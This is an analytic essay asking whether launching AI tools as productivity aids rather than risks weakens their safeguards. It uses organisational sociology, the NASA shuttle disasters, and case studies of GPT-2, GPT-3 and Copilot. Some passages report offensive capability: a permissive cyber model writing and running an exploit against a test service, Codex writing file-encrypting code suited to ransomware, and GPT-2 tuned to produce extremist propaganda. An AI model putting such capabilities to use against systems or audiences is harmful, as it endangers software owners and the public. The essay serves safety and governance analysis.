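# Does the way an AI capability is introduced decide its safeguards?

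## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

When a company or government introduces an artificial intelligence (AI) system, it also describes what the system is for and what problem it raises. This description is the system's framing. For example, a company might present a program that writes software as a way for programmers to finish their work sooner, and a program that finds security holes in software as something to keep from criminals, even though the two draw on overlapping skills. Safeguards, or controls, are measures that limit the harm a system can do. They range from simple identity checks to laws that require an outside inspection.

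One claim is that introducing AI capabilities as productivity tools, such as coding agents and office automation, leads to weaker controls than introducing them as risks. If so, a developer could reduce its obligations by describing a capability differently, and a regulator who relied on product descriptions would scrutinize the wrong products. However, any difference in controls may only reflect that office software is generally less dangerous than the systems companies warn about.

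### Three strengths of the claim

The strong claim is that framing decides safeguards. If only the description changes, while the model (the trained program at the core of an AI product), the customers and the law stay the same, the controls change too. A single counterexample can seriously weaken this claim. For example, if an office tool shipped with strict controls on its first day because its developer's tests had found a danger, something besides the description influenced its controls.

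The more modest first-defaults claim is that framing sets the controls a product has at launch, and that later events such as accidents, press criticism or new laws revise them. Sociologists who study organisations have proposed reasons why a first description might have this effect. Testing the claim requires a dated record of the controls at launch, the later changes to them, and what prompted those changes. The claim could still be true even if a survey two years after launch found no gap.

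The association claim is only that framing and safeguards go together. A tally across many products is enough to support it. With such a tally, an inspector who has limited time could treat a productivity label as a rough sign of weak safeguards. The tally gives no reason to think that relabelling a product would change its safeguards.

### Framings and safeguards

Productivity framing presents a capability as a way to get work done faster or better. Risk framing presents it as a danger that must be contained. Security-purpose framing presents it as a tool for defence, policing, intelligence or war. People can frame the same small camera drone in all three ways. A farm supplier sells it for checking crops, an airport warns that it is a hazard to aircraft, and a police force buys it to watch a crowd.

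AI launches often mix framings. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models in June 2026, a single announcement described months of engineering work compressed into days, warned that the model's cybersecurity skills could cause serious damage without safeguards, and offered a version to people who defend critical software. A researcher therefore has to decide which framing applies to each product and audience, preferably before looking at the safeguards. Otherwise, they can nearly always find a sentence in the launch text that fits the result.

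Safeguards also come in several kinds, and cars offer a familiar version of each.

- Access control limits who may use a system. For cars this is the driving licence. For AI it might be a rule that only vetted security professionals can open an account.
- A model-level safeguard limits what a model will do or answer, much as a speed limiter does in a car. A chatbot that declines to write a scam email has one.
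- An environment-level safeguard limits what a system can reach, as bollards keep cars out of a pedestrian street. A developer might run an AI system in a sandbox, a sealed-off space with a few files and no internet connection.
- An institutional safeguard is an outside or organisational check. The yearly roadworthiness inspection is one, and AI has audits, licences and required reports.

Environment-level safeguards matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. An agent can change files or fill in web forms itself, whereas a chatbot replies with text and a person decides what to do with it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agent products. To qualify, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls (uses of outside software) on its own and alter things on a computer, among other requirements.

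A coding agent reads, writes and runs software for a user. Since software can do almost anything on a computer, the word "coding" may understate what such an agent can do. Staufer and colleagues selected products for general-purpose ability "regardless of how they are advertised", so they included Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and left out GitHub Copilot, which they classed as a narrow coding tool.

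A classifier is a smaller model that screens requests or answers and can block or reroute them. For example, when one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request about cybersecurity, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. A system card is a developer's published report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or product. Anthropic's (2025) card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers safety tests before release, tests for "reward hacking" (scoring well by exploiting a loophole in the task), and tests of how the models behave when they operate a computer or write code.

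Outsiders learn about many safeguards only from documents of this sort, so an undocumented safeguard can look like a missing one. Staufer and colleagues therefore wrote "none found" where they found no public information about a feature, and "none" only where they had confirmed that it was absent.

### Why "weaker" has no single scale

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 published frameworks and sorted nearly all of them into 23 groups. Rules about who may use a system, methods for aligning a model with human values, and testing and auditing are in separate groups. No formula converts one kind of measure into another, and it is hard to imagine one that could equate an audit with some number of refusals.

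The difficulty arises in practice because developers trade one kind of safeguard against another. A product can be open to everyone but heavily filtered, or closed to most people but lightly filtered. OpenAI does both with a single model. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access to GPT-5.5. General users get the default version with standard safeguards. Security workers whom OpenAI has verified get fewer refusals. A smaller group, subject to stronger verification and tighter account controls, gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version.

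OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request to write a working attack on a publicly known software flaw. The default version refused. The version for verified defenders wrote the attack but would not run it against a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do that and used it to break into a test service. GPT-5.5-Cyber would therefore rank as the least controlled version by number of refusals but the most controlled by number of eligible users.

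*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that biological foundation models, large models that work on biological data, cannot refuse requests because they have no representation of what a user intends. Their safety therefore depends mostly on outside controls. The paper treats access control as the most important of these because it determines whether anyone can enforce the later safeguards. A researcher who scored such a model on its refusals would give it zero, whatever other safeguards its developer had put in place.

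A finding that safeguards are "weaker" therefore has to specify the kind of safeguard and the harm. A sandbox protects a user's files from an agent's mistakes, but it does little about a chatbot that gives useful advice to a criminal. A stricter safeguard also doesn't always protect more. Anthropic said that it had tuned Fable 5's classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, so some of what looks like extra control is false positives.

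### Rival explanations and reverse causation

Suppose that productivity tools do turn out to have weaker controls, on some agreed measure. Framing would still be only one candidate explanation.

The most obvious rival explanation is that an AI's capability decides its safeguards. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) argues that organisations should match their controls to the actions an agent can take by itself, such as running code, searching the internet or modifying documents, with more scrutiny for riskier systems. An organisation that followed this advice would put lighter controls on a tool that only edits documents, however it was advertised. There is some evidence that developers respond to capability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after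 tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The expected user also affects the safeguards. OpenAI's three access levels depend on who is asking and whether that person is authorized to do the work. A developer might likewise leave more decisions to professional programmers than to the general public, expecting programmers to notice a bad command before they approve it.

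The form of release limits which safeguards are possible. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot reliably screen its use with a classifier or withdraw it from a customer who misuses it. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues, notes that misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace. If one product is downloadable and another runs only on the developer's servers, their controls will differ for that reason alone.

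Law and liability are a rival explanation that is harder to separate from framing. A statute may require a test for one product and not for another, and liability rules affect how much of the cost of an accident falls on the developer. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. But under many laws, the rules that apply to a product depend on its intended purpose, meaning the use that its maker states. In those cases the maker's description changes the legal duty and the duty changes the safeguards, so framing affects the safeguards through the law. Law is a rival explanation only where the legal duty does not depend on what the maker says.

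Competition could produce the same pattern. Economists and policy researchers call it a race to the bottom when competitors cut safety precautions to gain an advantage over one another. If more firms compete to sell office and coding tools than to sell specialised security models, controls on the office tools may be weaker for commercial reasons. The remaining alternative explanation is that controls are tightened in response to incidents. A product that has been on the market for years has had more time for such incidents to occur, so it is unfair to compare an old product with a new one. Both the incident explanation and the first-defaults claim allow for controls that change after something goes wrong, but only the first-defaults claim gives a reason to expect a gap at launch.

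A risk framing may accompany a restriction without causing it. A developer may choose the framing because it has already measured a danger. Anthropic, for example, said it released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of security defenders and infrastructure providers in April 2026 because models of that class had reached a threshold at which they presented significant risks. If such a measurement led to both the warning and the restriction, the warning had no effect of its own. A developer might also decide on a restriction first, perhaps because it is short of computing power, and then cite danger to explain it. Internal records showing the order of the test, the decision and the announcement would help to distinguish these explanations, but outsiders seldom see them.

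### Three informative comparisons

Without such records, the best evidence comes from cases where some of the rivals cannot vary.

One way to test the claim is to compare the same model under two descriptions, which rules out capability as the explanation for any difference in safeguards. Anthropic's developer guide, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says that the two products share the same capabilities but that only Fable 5 includes safety classifiers. However, Fable 5 went to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders, so the expected user could also explain the difference. A better test would keep the customers the same too, as when one developer offers the same people its model as a chatbot, a coding agent and an office agent.

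Another way to test the claim is to compare models of similar ability from two developers. In May 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* that recent security testing put GPT-5.5 nearly level with Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 for general work with standard safeguards, while Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to a limited group. This large difference in access, despite a small difference in measured skill, is evidence against a simple rule that capability alone determines safeguards. It falls well short of showing that the way a capability is introduced determines them, because the companies also differ in their safety policies, customers and supply of computing power, and whether the models are similar depends on which test one trusts.

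The last design follows one product before and after its description changed. The company stays the same, and the capability often changes little. Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that stores snapshots of a user's screen, is a candidate. But companies rarely change a description for no reason. If a scandal led a company to rewrite both its marketing and its controls, the new wording would not explain the new controls. A change of wording that came months before any change in controls, with no scandal or new law in between, would be better evidence that framing affects safeguards than two changes on the same day.

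### An invented example

Suppose 100 AI products are on sale, half with a productivity framing and half with a risk framing. A researcher checks whether each product has a classifier that blocks requests for help with hacking, and collects each developer's rating of how well its product can hack.

| Rated hacking ability | Productivity framing: products with the classifier | Risk framing: products with the classifier |
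|---|---|---|
| High | 8 of 10 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Low | 4 of 40 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| All products | 12 of 50 (24%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

Highly capable products have the classifier 80% of the time under either framing, and less capable ones have it 10% of the time. The bottom row shows a gap between framings, 66% for risk-framed products and 24% for productivity products, only because most of the capable products carry a risk framing. These figures support the association claim, since the label does predict the control, but they don't support the strong claim.

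Comparing products at equal ability has a weakness, however, because the ratings depend on the tests behind them, and a developer that thinks of its product as office software may never test whether it can hack. Suppose that 20 of the 40 productivity products in the low row are actually highly capable, and that 2 of that row's 4 classifiers belong to them. Once the researcher moves them to the correct row, 10 of 30 highly capable productivity products have the classifier, or 33%, against 80% of the risk-framed ones. The low row stays at 10% for both. Framing would then seem to matter, because it led developers to skip the hacking test. The original table would look the same whether or not those 20 products were misrated, so the researcher can find out only by running the hacking test on all 40 productivity products rated low.

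## How a description can shape controls in organisations and governments

Sociologists and political scientists have studied how people's understanding of a technology affects the way they control it. Their cases come from a consulting firm, the US space agency NASA and national politics, and most long predate today's AI products. These researchers propose that a description may affect which tests a team runs, who has to prove what before a launch, which government body has authority, and whether officials feel bound by the ordinary rules.

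### What a frame includes and leaves out

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text. A writer who does this promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment, a remedy, or some combination of these. Entman's example is American news coverage during the cold war, which presented civil wars abroad as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression, and favoured US support for the other side.

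The remedy that a description implies matters most for safeguards. Suppose a company requires an identity check that delays new customers of its coding agent. The check adds to the problem of lost time if the company introduced the agent as the answer to slow, repetitive programming, but it is part of the solution if the company introduced the agent as something criminals could use to break into computers.

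Entman's main evidence that wording can change a decision is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this wording, 72% of participants chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same options by the number of deaths, so that the certain option became "400 people will die", only 22% chose it.

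This is strong evidence that a description can matter when the facts stay the same. But the participants based their judgments on only a few sentences, whereas a company's safety team has test results and colleagues who disagree. Entman also cautions that a frame in a text may not influence readers, because they interpret the text through ideas they already hold.

What a frame omits may matter as much as its wording. Robert Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, the American news debate covered only two remedies, going to war soon or imposing sanctions first and probably going to war later. Political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the press seldom treated it as an option. Similarly, a product team might debate whether to launch an email agent in March or May and never discuss whether the agent should be able to send messages without approval.

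### How one firm's technologists skipped their usual trials

A public description can affect a product's controls only if it influences, or reflects, what the people who build and install the product think. In *Technological Frames*, Orlikowski and Gash (1993) use "technological frame" to mean the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people use to understand technology in their organisation. Such a frame exists in people's minds, so it is distinct from the wording a company uses to frame a product at launch.

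They illustrated the concept with a large consulting firm, which they called Alpha, that had bought Lotus Notes for all its consultants. Notes combined email, shared databases and online discussions. One of the two researchers spent five months in 1991 following its arrival in one of Alpha's offices. She observed meetings and training classes and conducted 91 interviews, some with staff at the firm's headquarters and technology offices.

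Alpha's head of technology tried a demonstration copy of Notes and decided within an hour that it was a breakthrough. The firm usually gave a new system to technical staff, ran a pilot, monitored how selected groups used it, and then installed it in phases. For Notes he chose "no prototypes, no pilots, no lengthy technical evaluation". He believed Notes would transform the firm and become more valuable as more people used it. His staff then installed it in one office a week. He had classed Notes as a competitive advantage that the firm needed quickly, and that description led him fairly directly to drop the trial stage, when staff might have noticed problems.

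The technologists also concluded that Notes raised no new questions about security or confidentiality. They left these matters to each database's owners and relied on the firm's existing norms. But many consultants worried that colleagues could look up pay and performance reviews, that managers might take client information to a competitor, and that a court could demand the databases in a malpractice suit.

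This only partly fits the claim that productivity framing weakens controls. The consultants generally expected less of Notes than the technologists did, and many took it for an email program or a way to save some time. Yet the consultants worried about security, while the technologists, who expected a revolution, did not. Both groups thought of Notes as a tool for getting work done, so productivity framing cannot explain why they disagreed. Their incentives might explain it. A consultant would take the blame for a leak or a wrong answer, whereas the technologists measured success by the number of copies installed and servers running. Orlikowski and Gash think this measure probably reflected how the firm evaluated the technologists.

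The study is also relevant to the first-defaults claim that framing sets the controls at launch and later events revise them. Orlikowski and Gash expected early interpretations to be hard to change because people build them into routines and work habits. But they based this on separate research, and five months at Alpha was too short to test it. The main problem they observed was also underuse rather than a security breach, as most consultants used Notes for little beyond email.

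In an AI company, the equivalent decision would be which team reviews a launch and which checklist it uses. A product manager might send a coding agent to reviewers of developer tools, who check whether it damages files. The agent might never reach the staff who test whether a model helps with hacking, even though nobody decided to skip that test.

### Warning signs and the burden of proof at NASA

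The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing its seven astronauts, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying why NASA had kept flying shuttles when it knew the seals were getting damaged, and published a book about it in 1996.

NASA won support for the shuttle by telling Congress that it would work like a bus, carrying people and cargo into space on a regular schedule and paying for much of its own operation. After the fourth flight, NASA's leaders declared the shuttle "operational", meaning the test period was over. Vaughan (1997) writes in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that this declaration made further developmental testing impossible. As long as engineers had figures showing that the boosters were safe to fly, they could not interrupt the schedule to find out why the seals behaved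 as they did.

"Normalization of deviance" is Vaughan's term for how the engineers came to accept the warning signs. They had expected no damage to the O-rings. When they first found some, they calculated that a second O-ring would act as a backup and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. That decision became a precedent for the next flight. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they also added a heat-resistant putty as a sealant, and the shuttle kept returning. By mid-1985, O-ring erosion occurred on every flight, and the engineers took this regularity to mean that they understood the problem.

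Vaughan found that managers had followed every NASA rule for launch decisions, and that this reassured them. An AI company could likewise complete its whole checklist while gradually accepting faults it would once have rejected. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes the wrong file. If its developer has declared it ready for everyday use and users can usually restore the file, the engineers may record the deletions as a known issue. They would then compare next month's number of deletions with this month's instead of with zero.

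On the night before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof fell on the people who wanted to delay it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature at the coldest previous launch, which had the worst damage to its O-ring seals. NASA's engineering culture required quantitative evidence, and the engineers' charts were inconsistent, with some data suggesting that the seals would hold at 30 degrees and other data showing problems at 75. NASA managers challenged the analysis, and four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation. Vaughan argues that, in retrospect, concern and hunches should have been enough to stop a launch, even though NASA needed quantitative evidence to approve one.

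NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, 17 years later. Foam debris had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and engineers had come to accept this too. Vaughan adds in *System Effects* that safety staff did not hear about a problem unless engineers had defined it as serious. The safety staff, whose job was to object, therefore depended on the project team's description of the risk.

The "operational" label can't explain everything. NASA always stopped flights to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, so the loss of control mainly affected ambiguous hazards. NASA also changed the label after Challenger. A presidential commission recommended that it treat the shuttle as permanently experimental, and NASA repeatedly promised to do so at press conferences. It also tightened many procedures, but its safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw,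 and Vaughan reports that budget decisions by the White House and Congress undermined other improvements. In the years before Columbia, NASA was again treating the shuttle as operational. This is evidence against the strong claim, since the new description did not produce lasting controls without the money and authority to support them.

### Which government body takes charge

In government, a description can also affect who makes the rules. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones study this by separating an issue's image, which is how the public and officials understand it, from its venue, the institution with authority to decide on it. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for their 1993 book, describes a study of eight issues in twentieth-century American politics, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety. They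 tracked these issues with news indexes, congressional records and regulatory data.

In 1955, many Americans believed that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter". Some scholars argue that in periods of enthusiasm like this, an industry and sympathetic officials build institutions that favour the industry and can last for decades. The US Atomic Energy Commission, for example, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Two decades later, the public considered nuclear power dangerous and the favourable arrangements had begun to collapse. Pesticides had a similar history. In 1957, the Department of Agriculture convinced others that it could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed almost the entire South from the air. By the late 1970s, people associated pesticides with cancer and toxic waste.

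Which institution handles an issue matters because different institutions can be receptive to different definitions of it at the same time. An agriculture department is likely to treat a pesticide as a question of crop yields, while a health agency is likely to treat it as a question of poisoning. Each has its own experts, tests and legal powers. Describing an AI system as "business software" or a "potential weapon" could influence which ministry or legislative committee claims the subject, and therefore which tests a developer has to pass. If the body in charge won't listen to opponents, they can promote a different description of the issue and take their complaint to a body that will.

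However, a frightening image does not determine what the controls will be. Baumgartner and Jones point out that drug abuse and child abuse have no politically legitimate defenders, yet policies on them can range from education and treatment to criminal penalties. By analogy, two governments could agree that an AI system is dangerous and still choose very different safeguards, such as a public warning in one country and a licence in the other.

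### Security language and exceptional measures

A description can affect what powers a government claims over an issue, as well as which office handles it. Ole Wæver, a scholar of international relations, introduced the concept of securitization for cases in which a government treats an issue as a matter of security and claims extraordinary powers to deal with it. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, he compares saying "security" to making a promise or a bet, because saying the word is itself an act. A state representative who says it claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block a threat.

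For Wæver, a security threat must be one that could undercut the state's political order and so make every other question irrelevant. He also warns that those in power can use the security label to gain control over an issue for their own purposes.

Wæver developed the theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book. In their version, a speaker attempts securitization by presenting something as a threat to survival. The attempt succeeds if an audience accepts that the threat justifies breaking rules that would otherwise apply. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the resulting responses can be extreme, potentially excessive and beyond the control of the legal and political system.

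Most warnings about AI would fall well short of suspending the ordinary rules. A developer that calls its model dangerous and then tests it more carefully is using risk framing, but it is still acting within those rules. A company also cannot suspend them for everyone else, as a government can, so by issuing a warning it can at most ask officials to act.

When officials do act, the exceptional measures can be stricter or looser than the ordinary ones. If officials present an AI system as the threat, they might ban it or restrict who can learn how it works. If they present a foreign rival as the threat and the AI system as the defence, they might instead free the system from the tests, privacy rules or purchasing procedures that apply to other software, as military exemptions can do. Speakers who use risk framing and those who use security-purpose framing may therefore choose almost the same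 words and get opposite results. The theory is also difficult to refute because either result seems to fit it. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording what officials named as the threat before looking at the controls.

### Predictions and disagreements

Orlikowski and Gash describe technological frames as a process theory, which explains how events unfold rather than how much an outcome varies. Neither they nor the other theorists set out to predict the strength of AI safeguards, so the predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms they propose.

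| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Entman's framing | Developers concentrate on safeguards against the problem named in the launch description and overlook others | A developer launches an office tool with strong safeguards against a misuse that the launch description omits |
| Technological frames | Staff who regard a product as office software run fewer misuse tests than they run on an equally capable product they regard as risky | Both products go through the same tests |
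| Normalization of deviance | After a company declares a product ready for everyday use, its staff come to accept small, repeated failures | Small failures quickly lead to new tests or tighter limits |
| Policy image and venue | A new public image brings in a different government body, and the rules change after that | The rules change while the same body stays in charge |
| Securitization | Once an audience accepts a threat to survival, officials set aside ordinary rules, against the AI system if it is the threat and in its favour if it is the defence | Officials keep to ordinary procedures, or make exceptions in the other direction |

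The sharpest disagreement is over how incidents after launch affect a company's controls. The first-defaults claim allows for incidents to make a company tighten them. Vaughan's account of the O-rings suggests that minor incidents can have the opposite effect, because each failure that does no serious harm becomes a reason to tolerate the next one. Researchers therefore have to separate small incidents from scandals. If a company ignored 50 small failures and then added a safeguard after one front-page story, its behaviour would be consistent with normalization followed by a public reaction.

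The theories also differ on the pace of change. Orlikowski and Gash expect early habits to persist, and the O-ring history is one of gradual drift. Baumgartner and Jones expect long periods of slow change broken by short bursts of rapid change. These patterns can coexist, since a company's engineers might gradually relax a safeguard over the same years that a legislature does nothing and then suddenly passes a law. But framing alone would not easily explain a safeguard that weakened steadily while the product's description stayed the same. The original description might have made the drift possible, as at NASA, but something else would have to explain its timing.

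### The strongest objections

People often choose a description to suit a decision they have already made. The Alpha study cannot rule this out, because the head of technology explained his reasons to the researchers well after the firm had bought Notes and may have remembered them as more orderly than they were. At NASA, the need for money from Congress led to both the comparison with a bus and the demanding launch schedule. If the schedule would have stopped the testing anyway, the word "operational" made little difference. Entman describes the frame in a news text as "the imprint of power", a record of which interests competed to dominate the text. On that view, a launch description might show who won an argument inside a company without having affected the outcome.

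Another difficulty is that a company rarely has just one frame. At Alpha, the technologists' view determined how Notes was introduced because they had the authority to buy and install it. The consultants' worries mostly affected how they used it themselves. The technologists themselves were inconsistent, keeping training short because they thought people were smart enough to work Notes out, while some did not want to teach users to build applications because they feared the damage users might do. An AI company's marketing staff may write the launch announcement while its safety staff work from a different understanding of the product. A researcher who coded only the announcement could then attribute the safeguards to a description that the safety staff had ignored.

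Researchers also tend to choose failures for case studies. Vaughan studied two accidents, and she acknowledges that warning signs look much clearer in hindsight than they did to the engineers at the time. Suppose that engineers in 90 of 100 similar programmes have accepted a recurring fault, and that two of the 100 then end in disaster by chance. There is an 81% chance that investigators will find an accepted fault in both, and they may well wrongly blame it. To find out whether accepting faults is dangerous, they would also have to look at the 98 programmes that didn't fail.

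This problem affects Baumgartner and Jones less because they followed each issue for 50 to 80 years, through periods of public enthusiasm as well as criticism. Few AI products have even a five-year record, and reporters and regulators are more likely to investigate a launch that went wrong than an office agent whose developer quietly gave it strong safeguards.

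## GPT-2 and GitHub Copilot

OpenAI introduced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 with a warning about misuse. In June 2021, the Microsoft-owned software site GitHub introduced Copilot as an assistant for programmers. Copilot ran on a more capable OpenAI model. If the way a capability is introduced decides its safeguards, GPT-2 should have had stricter controls than Copilot and kept them.

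### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 continued any text a user gave it by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, the launch announcement of February 14, 2019, framed GPT-2 in terms of both benefits and risks. It said such models could lead to writing assistants and better translation, but warned that people could also use them to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts. Because of these risks, OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published only a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size.

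OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but withholding it would limit how many organisations could publish something similar at first, which would give researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

In May, OpenAI published a version with 355 million parameters and gave the two larger versions to partners in AI and security. It reasoned that this version produced less coherent text than the full model, and that many others could already train something comparable. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported that OpenAI released the full model and its weights on November 5.

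By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Its partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might. In a survey OpenAI published in November, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model.

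Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could generate propaganda for them. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy in real use. Still, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing.

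Some critics thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* criticised both the decision and media coverage that described AI research as "too dangerous to release". MIT Technology Review reported that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni questioned whether the fanfare was warranted. The Gradient also published an opposing article, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media was easier to generate than ever and that people had come to rely on social media for the truth to an unprecedented degree. The lack of observed misuse doesn't show which side was right, because OpenAI had shared the full model only with partners until November, so most of the record concerned the smaller versions.

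The last few months of the restriction are some evidence that the framing itself had an effect. Other groups released larger language models after August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. By then, the model's size was a weaker reason to withhold it than in February.

After November, anyone could run or retrain GPT-2 without asking OpenAI. Some people had already put the smaller versions to other uses. In July, DeepTabNine had turned GPT-2, which was introduced with a misuse warning, into a tool that completed programmers' code.

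### Reviews and waiting lists for GPT-3

On June 11, 2020, OpenAI (2020) offered its next family of models, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API), which let developers' software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive a reply. OpenAI presented the API as a general-purpose commercial product but strictly controlled access to it. Developers had to request a place in a private beta, and OpenAI reviewed each proposed application before it could go live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to address misuse. OpenAI could also cut off customers who used the API for spam or harassment.

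This is evidence against the strong claim, since a capability introduced as a product had tight controls from the start. OpenAI's earlier warning may have influenced those controls. The announcement included a question about what OpenAI would do about misuse, given its statements on GPT-2. OpenAI answered that misuse is hard to prevent once a model is public, whereas an API let it limit access to approved customers and uses. The way a developer describes the risks of one product may therefore affect the controls on its next product, even if it describes that one differently.

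OpenAI also had commercial and practical reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models. When it explained the choice, it listed revenue first, the cost and expertise needed to run such large models second, and its ability to respond to misuse third.

By September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access to the API (OpenAI, 2020). It removed the waiting list on November 18, 2021, and credited its progress on safeguards for the change. It still reviewed developers' apps before they went live, offered developers a free content filter, and prohibited several kinds of content, including malware (OpenAI, 2021).

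OpenAI loosened its reviews the following year. From October 25, 2022, developers who complied with its policies no longer had to wait for approval, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows that on November 9 the company also stopped requiring developers to register their applications, and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. In an explanation that a user copied into another thread, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company said it expected monitoring to prevent misuse more effectively while "reducing up-front friction for developers".

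The complaint about friction fits the productivity framing, because reviews take up time that the product should save developers. But OpenAI had also learned from two years of use, and reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that misuse of its API often took different forms from those it had feared most. That is a good reason to spend less effort on predicting misuse and more on watching what customers do. OpenAI still requires some approvals, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) includes them for national security and law enforcement uses.

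### Copilot's launch as a pair programmer

GitHub called Copilot an "AI pair programmer", after the practice of two programmers working together at one computer. As a programmer types, Copilot sends part of the code to a remote server and suggests a continuation, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Its model descended from Codex, a family of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub. One research version of Codex had 12 billion parameters, eight times as many as GPT-2.

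*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) quotes GitHub's launch material for Copilot as acknowledging that the training data included insecure code and that Copilot could reproduce the same patterns. GitHub advised programmers to use Copilot with "testing practices and security tools, as well as your own judgment". It kept Copilot in a technical preview for a year, then opened it to all developers on June 21, 2022, the date of the GitHub announcement cited in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023).

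| System | Documented safeguards at or soon after launch | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Only the smallest version public; full model, training data and training code withheld | Larger versions published in May and August 2019, and the full weights in November 2019 |
| GPT-3 API (June 2020) | Private beta; review of each application; OpenAI could end access | Free content filter added by November 2021, when the waiting list ended; wait for approval ended in October 2022 and registration in November 2022 |
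| Copilot (June 2021) | Technical preview; limits on the rate of requests; model kept on a remote server; advice to test the code | Open to all developers in June 2022 |

The advice to programmers was the only safeguard on Copilot's list aimed directly at insecure code. OpenAI had done much of the work of studying GPT-2's misuse, whereas GitHub left much of the checking of Copilot's output to users. Presenting Copilot as a productivity tool could explain this difference, since built-in checks might slow it down. The kind of user GitHub expected explains it at least as well, because a programmer can read and test a suggestion, while someone who reads a fake news article has no part in producing it.

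### OpenAI's own risk work on Codex

OpenAI studied the dangers of Codex even though GitHub was introducing Copilot as a helper. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (July 2021) includes a hazards section covering over-reliance, bias, jobs, security and the law. The researchers said they focused on risks because they expected the benefits to be more obvious to users.

The researchers tested whether Codex could help criminals. It struggled to write code for two common kinds of attack, which slip commands into a database query or a system command. However, it easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a folder, which could form part of a ransomware program. It was also worse at finding security flaws than even rudimentary scanning tools. The researchers concluded that Codex did not make malware materially easier to develop. This conclusion applied only to the models of 2021, which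 came well before GPT-5.5 could write working attacks.

Section 2's theory of technological frames predicts that staff who regard a product as office software will test it less for misuse. The Codex tests count against that prediction, at least for OpenAI's researchers. The researchers were less thorough in testing the everyday risk that an honest programmer would receive insecure code. They tested for only one kind of weakness, badly configured encryption. Codex models of every size often used clearly insecure settings, and larger models were not reliably better. The researchers called for a larger study of common flaws.

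Codex wrote worse code when the user's existing code contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt asked for correct code. The drop in quality was greater in larger models. Since Codex continues text in the most likely way, it tends to follow bad code with more bad code.

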